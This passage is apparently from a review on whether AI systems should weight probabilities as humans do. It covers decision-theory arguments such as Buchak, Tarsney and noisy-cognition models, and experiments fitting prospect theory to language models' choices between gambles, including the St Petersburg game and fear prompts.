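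Buchak's conditions allow the risk function r to be inverse-S-shaped. A single function of this shape even predicts the direction of each preference in Tversky and Kahneman's fourfold table, because a 95% chance of losing $100 is also a 5% chance of losing nothing, and the function overweights that 5%. But Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* gives an example at even odds that it can't account for, in which people prefer a sure $490 to a 50:50 chance of winning $1,000, but prefer a 50:50 chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. With linear utility, the first preference requires r(0.5) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51. Prospect theory can accommodate both because it treats gains and losses separately, which Buchak's theory does not attempt to do.

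Showing that a risk attitude is permissible is also a weak defence of it. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) distinguishes coherent risk attitudes from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be perfectly coherent, but most people would say they give the worst case too much importance. Human weights are coherent, but whether they are reasonable depends on the argument for them. Buchak defends the Allais choices on the grounds that a guaranteed million has a far better worst case than the gamble, which supports caution but doesn't justify overpaying for a lottery ticket.

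Some evidence suggests that people endorse their weights on reflection. Buchak cites MacCrimmon's study of executives, who also judged which of two prepared arguments was more logical. In one experiment about 40% made the Allais choices but 80% preferred the argument for them, and in another, with the options described more qualitatively, 50% preferred it. The philosopher James Joyce objects that the choices could equally come from loss aversion and a shifting reference point, which he and Buchak both consider irrational. In the study that addresses this directly, Adam Oliver gave only 38 people a health version of the problem in 2003, and 14 made Allais choices. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them.

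Armendt also doubts that one risk function should apply to every gamble. Buchak's theory requires the same weights for a gamble that can win or lose 10 units of utility and one that can win or lose a billion, if the probabilities are the same. Armendt sees no obvious reason why a person shouldn't be more cautious when the bad outcome is slow death by torture. Anyone building a model with a risk attitude would also have to decide whether to use the same risk function for small bets and medical decisions.

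### Noisy minds and limited time

The second line of defence grants that the weights distort the probabilities and argues that the distortion is useful. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, assume that the brain stores a probability p as a noisy signal,

m = F(p) + ε

where F is an internal scale and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The brain then works back from the signal to an estimate of p. It averages the probabilities that could have produced the signal, giving more weight to those that fit it well and to those that are common in its experience (its prior). This average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

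Most of the distortion comes from the shape of F. The log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), for example, stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1 and squeezes those in the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the signal lands on the point for 10%. One standard deviation below that point is 6.3%, and one above is 15.5%. The noise is symmetrical on the internal scale, but it covers a wider range of probabilities above 10% than below. If all probabilities are equally common beforehand, the average of the candidates is therefore higher than 10%. Near 90%, the wider range is on the lower side, so the average is pulled down instead.

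When the noise is small, Tong and colleagues' general formula gives the average error in this example as

2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The error is positive below one half, negative above it, and zero at 0, one half and 1. With σ = 0.5, a 10% chance becomes 13.6% on average and a 90% chance becomes 86.4%. Plotted against the true probability, the estimates form an inverse S that crosses the diagonal at one half, whereas Prelec puts the human crossing at about a third. A prior that makes small probabilities more common than large ones can explain this difference, because it shifts all the estimates down. A prior proportional to (1 − p)² moves the crossing to exactly one third.

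A rival explanation is that estimates drift inwards because nobody can answer below 0 or above 1. Tong and colleagues show that this drift would be strongest at the two ends, where the human curve has no distortion. They infer that the internal scale must be finest near 0 and 1. They tested this on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a display were a given colour. A version of their model with an unrestricted scale fitted these judgements best, and the fitted scale was finest at the ends. They report the same for lottery prices and risky choices. In a new experiment, they clustered the dot percentages around two values. People's priors shifted to match the clusters, but the scale kept its shape.

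Estimating dots depends on perception, though, and people have little trouble reading a printed "10%". In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues therefore place the noise later, when a person multiplies and compares. They simulated choices between pairs of gambles and searched for the value and weighting curves that earned the most. Without noise, the best curves were straight lines, but with noise, both flattened out as the quantities grew. This flattening ranks some gambles wrongly, but it spreads the scores of similar gambles further apart, so noise reverses fewer choices overall.

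Juechems and colleagues got the human inverse-S curve, rather than one that only flattens, by giving the agent a second goal of avoiding unpredictable outcomes. They multiplied each gamble's expected value by 1 − H, where H is its entropy, a measure of unpredictability that peaks at 0.69 for an even chance. Under this goal, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $15. That is already a very strong attitude to risk, so the simulation can't show that noise alone makes human weights optimal.

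Their two experiments, with 200 online participants, support part of the account. One group received the outcome of the gamble they chose, and the other received its expected value for certain. Prospect theory's curve fitted the first group better, and the flattening curve fitted the second. But when one option was a sure amount, the first group's curve reversed, with γ above 1, meaning that they gave small probabilities too little weight. It is hard to regard the curve as a settled attitude if changing the options can reverse it.

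*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu) considers decisions with so many possible outcomes that a person can imagine only a few. If people imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability, they will almost never think of a rare disaster. In one example, based on riding a motorcycle without a helmet, the rider has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster in which they would lose a billion units of utility, an expected loss of about 1,000. The rider would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster once.

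In Lieder and colleagues' solution, a person imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how far their utility lies from the average, then gives less weight to the ones that this rule brings up too often. The correction is incomplete when the sample is small, so extreme outcomes keep some extra influence. A person who applies the rule to the ticket imagines a win half the time. After two draws the estimate is $1,000 if both were wins, $10 if there was one of each, and nothing if both were losses, for an average of $255. Nobody needs to sample a gamble with two stated outcomes, though. Lieder and colleagues themselves contrast real decisions with laboratory gambles on this point, although they also apply their model to such gambles.

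A language model given a 1% chance of $1,000 can write down 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. In simulations by Juechems and colleagues, straight weights work best for an agent that can do this reliably. Models do make arithmetic errors, and they usually choose their words with some randomness, but there is no reason to expect either to have the form that makes human weights useful, so a calculator is a better remedy than distorted weights.

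The sampling argument is stronger when a model has to generate the outcomes itself. A model helping to plan a mountain trip will consider a handful of scenarios, which should probably include an avalanche even if one is very unlikely. The model can still use the avalanche's actual probability when it compares the options. Lieder and colleagues' argument supports paying extra attention to rare extremes, but a model that can fully correct for that extra attention doesn't need to give them extra weight.

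### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Linear weights also have problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) gives a more practical case, based on Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Linear weights would therefore put that tiny reduction ahead of saving a billion people today.

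An expected-utility maximiser can avoid these results if utility levels off below some maximum. That is plausible for money but harder to accept for lives, since it implies that saving a further billion people eventually counts for almost nothing. The other option is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the day. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), by the philosopher Bradley Monton, defends a modern version.

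Any fixed threshold makes the advice depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. A one-in-1,000 risk of death is above Buffon's threshold, but if it consists of 100 different accidents, each with a chance of one in 100,000, each accident falls below it. Repeated risks also cause trouble. A worker who faces a one-in-20,000 risk each day could ignore it every morning and still have about a 40% chance of having the accident over 10,000 working days. A defender can reply that the threshold should apply to whole plans and to groups of similar outcomes, but then needs a rule for grouping them.

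Discounting small probabilities is the opposite of the human tendency to overweight them. For a chance of one in a million, Buffon's rule gives a weight of zero and linear weighting gives 0.000001. Prelec's curve gives about 0.004, which is 4,000 times the probability and would make anyone who followed it easier to exploit with promises of a fortune at long odds. (The curve may not apply to people who neglect such chances.) Buchak's p² gives a one-in-a-million chance of a gain a weight of one in a trillion, but it roughly doubles the weight of a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. The absurd cases therefore count against linear weights at the extremes, but they don't support human weights.

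Tarsney's alternative doesn't use probability weights. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone accepts that a dominated option is a bad choice. But the principle looks too weak to be very useful. For example, a 50% chance of 3 units doesn't dominate a sure 1 unit, because the sure option is more likely to deliver at least 1.

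Tarsney points out that people seldom know what they will have apart from the choice at hand, so either option adds to an uncertain background amount. Only the gamble reaches a given total t if it pays and the background is between t − 3 and t − 1. Only the sure unit reaches t if the gamble fails and the background is between t − 1 and t. The gamble is as likely to pay as to fail, and the first range is twice as wide as the second. Suppose the background is spread smoothly over hundreds of units and its probability falls slowly enough at the ends. For every t, the gamble is then more likely to reach t than the sure unit is, so the gamble now dominates.

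A long shot stochastically dominates a sure gain only if the background uncertainty is very large. If the choice is between a sure 1 unit and a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million, the gamble can raise the chance of reaching any given total by at most one in a million. The sure unit raises that chance by the probability that the background falls less than one unit short of the total. For the gamble to dominate, that probability must be below about one in a million for every total, so the background has to spread over at least a million units. With less spread, dominance leaves people free to decline the gamble, which fits Tarsney's intuition that such long shots are optional and requires no probability threshold.

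The same reasoning applies to the choice between the ticket and the sure $20. For someone who cares only about their eventual wealth, and whose other wealth is uncertain by tens of thousands of dollars, the $20 dominates the ticket because it gives a better chance of reaching any given total. The ticket reaches a total that the $20 would miss only if it wins, which has a 1% chance, and the person's other wealth falls within a particular $980 range. The $20 reaches a total that the ticket would miss if the ticket loses, which has a 99% chance, and other wealth falls within a particular $20 range. Multiplying each range by its chance gives 9.8 for the ticket and 19.8 for the $20. Human weights favour the ticket only because people apply them to the gamble in isolation. Rank-dependent weights applied to total wealth would favour the $20, because they respect dominance. The argument doesn't apply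 to someone who enjoys the draw, or who knows that they need exactly $1,000 by Friday.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a related objection to Buchak, that a million dollars is itself a gamble because it may lead to a happy life or a miserable one. They replaced each Allais prize with a bell curve of well-being, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. When the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form pˣ produced the Allais choices. Buchak answers that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst outcomes rarer. She adds that people who consider Allais's question treat the million as a certain good. This second answer is probably right about how people think, but it implies that their reasoning may not apply to real money.

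### Correcting the weights, and the evidence from riskless tasks

If human probability weights are errors, they distort what we infer about people's values from their choices. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker take this view in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health has a utility of 1, expected utility theory gives life with the illness a utility of 0.90. But if the patient weights a 90% chance at 0.71, as people typically do, that utility is only 0.71. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use prospect theory to infer the patient's utilities, correcting for loss aversion as well as probability weighting, and then use expected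 utility to recommend a treatment.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.71 could easily change a recommendation. The procedure is sound if expected utility is the right standard and the weights are errors. On Buchak's view, the procedure would remove part of what the patient cares about, so it can't be used to show that Buchak is wrong.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) offers more direct evidence. In its experiment, each lottery was described as a set of 100 boxes, for instance 10 with $25 and 90 with nothing. In the lottery, a computer opened one box at random and the participant received its contents. In the lottery's "mirror", the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, here $2.50 for certain. Both tasks present the same numbers, but only the lottery involves risk, so anyone who values this mirror at anything other than $2.50 is making a mistake,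 whatever their attitude to risk.

In the main run, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts. The fourfold pattern was roughly as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the people who distorted the mirrors most also tended to distort the lotteries most. Oprea concludes that the pattern largely reflects the difficulty of adding up a complicated object, is weak evidence of people's taste for risk, and should not count in welfare analysis.

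Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other quarter largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries in line with prospect theory. A revised abstract, posted as *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds that noisy answers can produce a fourfold pattern artificially. For example, a participant who picks at random from a list of amounts between $0 and $25 will on average overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

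In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea responds that the critics' result depends on looking at medians, and that even without the participants who made errors, the remaining mistakes on mirrors lean strongly towards the classical pattern. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends the median against the charge that it is unstable and unrepresentative. Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six careful people in ten value a mirror at exactly $2.50 and the other four value it higher, the mean shows a distortion that the median does not.

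The dispute leaves Oprea's broadest conclusion in doubt. People who understood the task still weighted probabilities in lotteries, and most of them also priced the mirrors correctly, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Juechems and colleagues' results support this, since the group that received expected values for certain did not show the inverse S. But complexity clearly produces some of what experimenters have measured as probability weighting, so a model that matched the average human γ would copy people's confusion along with whatever attitude to risk they have.

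Mirrors would also be a good test of a language model. If a model values both the lottery with 10 winning boxes and its mirror at $4, it has misinterpreted the task or got the sum wrong. If it values the mirror at $2.50 and the lottery at $4, it can do the sum and is responding to the risk. It could still have learned that response from human writing, without anyone deciding that it should.

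## Experiments in which models choose between gambles

Researchers have to infer decision weights and utilities together from choices, and several combinations often explain the same choices. For language models, the choices have so far been better evidence than the weights fitted to them. Recent reasoning models mostly follow expected value when the prompt gives the probabilities as numbers. Conversational models don't closely resemble either expected-value maximisers or people.

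### Estimating a weighting function

One method starts with a gamble's cash equivalent C, also called its certainty equivalent. Suppose the gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the value function is x^σ, where σ (sigma) is the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman put at 0.88. Then w(p) × x^σ = C^σ, so

w(p) = (C/x)^σ

The median student in a 1992 experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. The weight this implies for the 5% chance depends on how the student values money. It is 0.14 if value is linear in money, 0.18 if value is money raised to the power 0.88, and 0.37 if value is the square root of money. Offering a bigger prize doesn't help separate the weight from the value function, because under each of these functions the student would value the gamble at the same fraction of any prize. To separate them, researchers need either gambles at several probabilities and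 an assumed formula for the weighting function, or gambles with two non-zero prizes.

Most studies of language models use choices between pairs of gambles instead. They assume that the chance of picking option A depends on how far its value V(A) exceeds V(B):

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

β (beta) measures how consistently a chooser takes the option with the higher value. When β is near 0 the choice is random, and when it is very large the chooser nearly always takes the higher-valued option. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so researchers ask the same question many times and record how often each option is chosen. They then use a computer to find the values of σ, γ and β that best reproduce those shares.

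The method suits a chooser whose answers vary when a question is repeated, because the share of answers each option receives shows how close the two options are in value. If the chooser always gives the same answer, the results show only which option it ranks higher, and many combinations of σ and γ may fit that ranking.

The early results were mixed. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 made decent decisions between gambles described to it, but that small changes to a task could make its decisions much worse. In 2024 Jingru Jia and colleagues fitted prospect theory to three commercial models and found that they generally overweighted small probabilities, though the degree varied a good deal. Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo concluded in the same year that models' economic behaviour was neither fully human nor fully rational. None of these studies tested the reasoning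 models that came later.

### Twenty models and 360 people

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models, most of them from 2025, with 360 people in the United States. The models and the people were given the same three pairs of gambles, which resemble classic examples but have new numbers to make a model less likely to repeat a published answer. The last column below shows what someone with the 1992 parameters for gains (γ = 0.61 and an exponent of 0.88) would choose.

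| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Higher expected value | Choice with 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

Each pair also had a version with losses, in which an expected-value maximiser makes the opposite choice. The lowest probability was 10%, so the experiment can't show how models treat chances below 5%.

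Ge and colleagues asked each model every question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. They then correlated the choosers' shares across all the questions, including some that listed past outcomes instead of stating the chances. A correlation of 1 means that two choosers' shares rise and fall together perfectly.

The commercial models split into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had correlations above 0.8 with one another, as did the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations between the two groups were typically about 0.6 or lower. The open models split in the same way, and comparisons between related versions suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the split.

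The reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a simulated expected-value maximiser, while the conversational models stayed below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away. People had a correlation of 0.14 with the expected-value maximiser. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because the gambles they chose were ones on which people depart from expected value. This is plausible, since the 1992 parameters predict choices that go against expected value in two of the three pairs.

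The conversational models often departed from expected value in ways that people don't. Many changed their choice when the two options swapped places, and they reacted more strongly than people did to a change from gains to losses. In both respects, people behaved more like the reasoning models. A model that fails to maximise expected value may therefore be inconsistent rather than humanlike.

When Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence reason, most models' choices moved closer to expected value, but when they asked for a mathematical explanation, many moved away again. The choices of more than half of the reasoning models barely changed with either request.

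Ge and colleagues weakened the comparison with people by pooling the 360 participants into a single chooser. If half of them take an option and half refuse it, the pooled chooser seems to choose at random, even if each participant would always repeat their own answer. Ten answers from one model instead show how much that model's own choices vary.

### Why the fitted gamma is unreliable

GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly by expected value when it saw the chances as numbers, so its γ should be about 1. But Ge and colleagues' main estimate is 0.81, close to the estimate of 0.79 for people. A reader who saw only these two figures would conclude that GPT-5.1 overweights small probabilities about as much as people do.

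The three pairs can't pin γ down. Each gamble has a single non-zero outcome, so a chooser prefers the 20% chance of $4 to the 10% chance of $7 whenever

w(0.20) × 4^σ > w(0.10) × 7^σ

Very different parameters satisfy this condition.

| σ | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Value of 10% chance of $7 | Value of 20% chance of $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.142 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
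| 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.072 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

A 10% chance is overweighted in the first row and underweighted in the last, but the curvature of the value function offsets this. All three rows also give the same choices as expected value on the other two pairs, for both gains and losses. Even if value is linear in money, any γ from about 0.85 to 1.3 gives the same six choices.

The first and last rows are Ge and colleagues' own estimates for GPT-5.1, from two versions of prospect theory. Their main version has one β for gains and another for losses. The standard version has a single β and multiplies the value of every loss by λ (lambda). This number measures loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains.

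| Chooser | Chances given as | γ, main version | γ, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | numbers | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | past outcomes | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| People | numbers | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| People | past outcomes | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The large drop in γ for people, from 0.79 to 0.13, is not meaningful, because the formula gives implausible weights at γ = 0.13. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.011, a 20% chance slightly less, and an 80% chance about 0.011. This would mean that people prefer a 10% chance of a prize to a 20% chance of the same prize, which nobody believes.

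The two values of γ differ so much because the data hardly constrain γ, and the search for the best fit stopped in two different places. Ge and colleagues instead blame the standard version, because when every outcome is a loss, only the product of λ and β affects the choice. But none of their gambles mixes gains with losses, so the two versions are the same formula, with the main version's β for losses equal to the standard version's λ × β. They differ only in the limits the researchers set on each parameter, and both fit people's choices with the same mean squared error, 0.004.

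The confidence intervals also give reason to doubt the parameter estimates. For people, the 95% interval for γ in the main version runs from 0.01 to 2.21, which covers almost any shape of curve. For GPT-5.1, it runs from 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the estimate of 0.81 that it should contain. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the parameters. Their division of the models into two groups doesn't depend on these parameters, because the correlations are calculated directly from the choices.

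### Fear prompts and chances in words

A study with certainty equivalents reached a similar verdict on a reasoning model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. They fitted a version of Prelec's curve with an extra parameter b:

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^α)

With reasoning switched on, the fitted curve was close to the diagonal and the value exponent was about 1. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected value became larger. In the paper's example question, the choice is between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100.

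Tak and colleagues then induced fear in two ways. When they wrote a fearful persona or scene into the prompt, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. The fitted curve became strongly convex, so even high probabilities received low weights. Adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations had a milder effect. The model underweighted small and moderate probabilities, treated large ones almost normally, and still responded to expected value.

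Fear makes people more cautious too, and the fear prompt had the same effect on the model. But the strong curve in the fitted probability weights probably doesn't reflect distorted probabilities. In the paper's illustration, the model calculates that the gamble is better, then declines it because it assumes the user wants it to act afraid. The fitted value exponent also fell below 1 under fear, and consistent refusal to gamble can be explained by either very low probability weights or a sharply curved value function. The result still shows that a prompt can easily override a model's usual choices.

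Most real advice describes chances less precisely than "10%". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose when words replace numerical probabilities. They used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for fieldwork in Vietnam, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and gave each pair to each model 256 times. They told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values, and the other models not to reason. The results therefore describe quick answers, and the same models might choose differently without these instructions.

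Even when probabilities were stated as numbers, prospect theory described some models badly, failing Wang and colleagues' criteria for two of the seven. GPT-5-Mini met the criteria, but its fitted γ was 2.89, which would give a 10% chance a weight of about 0.001. For five open models, the researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities in both options with phrases such as "very unlikely" and fitted the parameters again.

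| Model | γ with numbers | γ with words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Three of the five models went from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them when words replaced numbers. Part of the change may have come from phrases that did not match the probabilities they replaced. To measure what a phrase meant to a model, Wang and colleagues had it choose between a numerical chance of $100 and a chance described by a phrase such as "likely", and looked for the number at which it switched. They then scaled each pair of phrases so that the two probabilities added up to 1. The phrase that replaced 10% works out to about 26% for Llama and 22% for Mistral, so these models no longer faced the same lotteries. The match was much better for Qwen2.5-14B, whose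 γ nearly doubled, but prospect theory had failed for this model and one other when the probabilities were given as numbers.

The switching points are hard to interpret. People in an earlier study took "possible" to mean about 60%, but the switching point for "possible" was 4.2% for GPT-5-Mini and 3.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The lowest stated chance on offer was 5%, so these figures mean only that both models usually preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a "possible" $100. The figures would be absurd as probability judgements, but they may instead reflect a dislike of unknown odds. Many people have this dislike, and Tak and colleagues found a strong preference for known odds in Qwen3-4B as well. A choice between a number and a word depends on both how the model reads the word and how it responds to unknown odds. Asking the model directly what percentage "possible" means would separate the two.

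### Rare events learned from outcomes

People tend to overweight a 10% chance of a large loss when it is stated, but underweight it when they learn about the gamble by watching its results. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Small samples explain part of it. In 20 draws, an event with a 10% chance happens twice on average, but there is about a 12% chance that it never happens, and it is more likely to happen fewer than two times than more than two.

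Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, looked for the gap in two small commercial models of 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model, and each of 110 people, chose 100 times between the same two options. They received no description of the payoffs, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid. In two of the four tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other was a gamble with a rare outcome:

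- The first gamble paid 1 point with a 90% chance and lost 10 points with a 10% chance, for an expected loss of 0.1.
- The second lost 1 point with a 90% chance and paid 10 points with a 10% chance, for an expected gain of 0.1.

Someone who maximises expected value refuses the first gamble and takes the second, while someone who ignores the rare event does the reverse. The models either saw the earlier rounds only in the running conversation or received the full record again before every choice. The bottom row of the table adds an imaginary player who always picks the option that did better in the previous round.

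| Chooser | Took the first gamble | Took the second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini, conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini, full record | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full record | 90% | 33% |
| Copies the last winner | 90% | 10% |

Both people and models acted as if they underweighted the rare event, and on the first gamble the models did so more than people did. On these averages alone, the models might seem to share the human tendency in a slightly stronger form.

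The order of the choices is evidence against that. Averaged over all four tasks, the models' choices matched those of the imaginary player 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The models reacted sharply in the round after a rare event, but the reaction had almost disappeared one round later. People's sensitivity to the rare event was lowest three rounds after it and then rose again, as if they thought another was due. People were also more likely to switch after any surprise, even one that gave them a reason not to. Those who had just avoided the first gamble took it 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, but only 48% of the time after seeing it win. Horowitz and Plonsky found nothing like this in the models.

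The problem persisted even though the models had the whole record of past payoffs and could easily have averaged them. Newer models do better at a related task. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities in their gambles with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes and asked for a single choice. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to expected value, and Gemini-2.5-Pro moved away from it somewhat. The conversational models moved far from expected value and somewhat towards human choices, more so with 20 outcomes than with 100. Open reasoning models also lost much of their advantage.

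People, by contrast, came closer to expected value with lists than with numbers. The models may therefore have resembled people more with lists partly because people's choices changed. With lists, the fitted γ for three of the four commercial conversational models was between 0.72 and 0.82, which would mean that they overweighted rare outcomes, whereas people in experience studies usually underweight them. But prospect theory fitted these models poorly, and the estimates come from the same three pairs of gambles, so they are weak evidence.

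### The St Petersburg game

None of the gambles in these tables involves a chance below 5%. The St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads, includes much smaller chances. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. The game's expected value is infinite, but at the usual randomness setting 26 of the models named a finite amount, as people do, with a median of $10.

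A small bid for the St. Petersburg game is not evidence that a model weights probabilities as people do, because the value function alone can produce one. Suppose someone has the 1992 value function, x^0.88, but weights probabilities correctly. The game's expected utility is then the sum of 2^(−n) × 2^(0.88n), or 2^(−0.12n), over every number of tosses n. This comes to about 11.5, the utility of a sure $16. Adding the 1992 human weighting curve makes the game more attractive, if the curve is taken literally at very small probabilities. There it behaves like p^0.61, so the terms grow like 2^(0.88n − 0.61n) = 2^(0.27n), and the value of the game is infinite again.

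Huang and colleagues changed the game to test whether the models' small bids came from anything like human reasoning about risk. In the most revealing version, the game ends after at most 20 tosses, and a player who has seen no heads by then wins 2^20 dollars. Each toss on which heads can first appear adds $1 to the expected value, and the case with no heads adds another $1, for a total of $21. At the same setting as before, 26 of the 28 models bid exactly $21.

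Limiting the game to 20 tosses can only make it worse. When the limit takes effect, the player wins 2^20 dollars, but the original game would have paid at least twice as much. The original therefore dominates the short version, and a consistent chooser must value the original at least as highly. The chooser above, with the 1992 value function and correct weights, values the short game at about $13 and the original at about $16. Yet the reported figures imply that at least 11 of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the better game and $21 for the worse one. No theory of choice that respects dominance, including rank-dependent weighting, can explain both bids.

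The most likely explanation is that the models reported the expected value when it was finite and named a reasonable-sounding sum when it was infinite, perhaps because so many texts about the paradox mention such sums. A model able to identify the expected value as infinite could still do this. When Huang and colleagues asked for the expected value first, 23 models still made finite bids.

The $21 bids are also the clearest sign of linear weighting at very small probabilities. Outcomes with a chance below 1% contribute $15 of the $21, and a model that bids the full amount does not discount any of that $15. But Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't work out the game's expected value, which makes this result more likely. They also tested no human participants and relied on earlier experiments to decide which changes in a bid counted as human.

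Other changes to the game had less consistent effects. When the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, about half the models bid $100, the most they could afford per game. When Huang and colleagues gave the player a low-, middle- or high-income job, at most six models raised their bids steadily with income. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 with the random setting turned off, but 73 of the 112 did not improve.

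### Prompts meant to remove bias

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested prompts intended to make models more rational. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. One question, on probability weighting, adapts two problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The first original problem offered a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5, and most people chose the gamble. The second offered a choice between a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 5, and most people chose the sure loss.

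Not one of the 400 answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B followed that human pattern, though the same models often did answer as people do on the other five questions about preferences, such as those on loss aversion and unknown odds. Bini and colleagues classed 92% of GPT-4's answers on probability weighting as rational, 28% of Llama's and none of Claude's or Gemini's. These percentages are weak evidence of whether a model weights probabilities linearly, because the two options in each original problem have the same expected value and an expected-value maximiser could pick either.

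The simplest remedy was one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers to the questions about preferences by 4.3 percentage points. A sentence that described the model as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by 3.9 points. Both effects are small, given that more than half the answers to many of these questions were irrational.

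Longer instructions did worse. For the three questions based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. The share of rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the single sentence, although the estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. They also tried summarizing prospect theory's main findings, including the overweighting of small probabilities, and then telling the models to avoid these mistakes. This cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20, though the evidence for the increase is weaker.

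Bini and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded the models. A detailed account of how people choose may also have made those choices a more likely continuation, regardless of the final instruction. Either way, a warning about human bias can push a model towards that bias, at least in models of that generation. A developer who wants expected-value choices would do better to have the model calculate the expected values and then to check its choices on gambles where linear and human weights lead to different choices.

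## What feedback training changes

Training changes a model's choices for everyone who uses it, while a prompt changes them in only one conversation. The equations of feedback training show how a model could acquire human probability weights from the people who rate its answers. Comparisons of models before and after training have found changes in caution, consistency and the odds that models state, but they provide much less evidence about decision weights and almost none about small probabilities.

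### From raters' preferences to a model's advice

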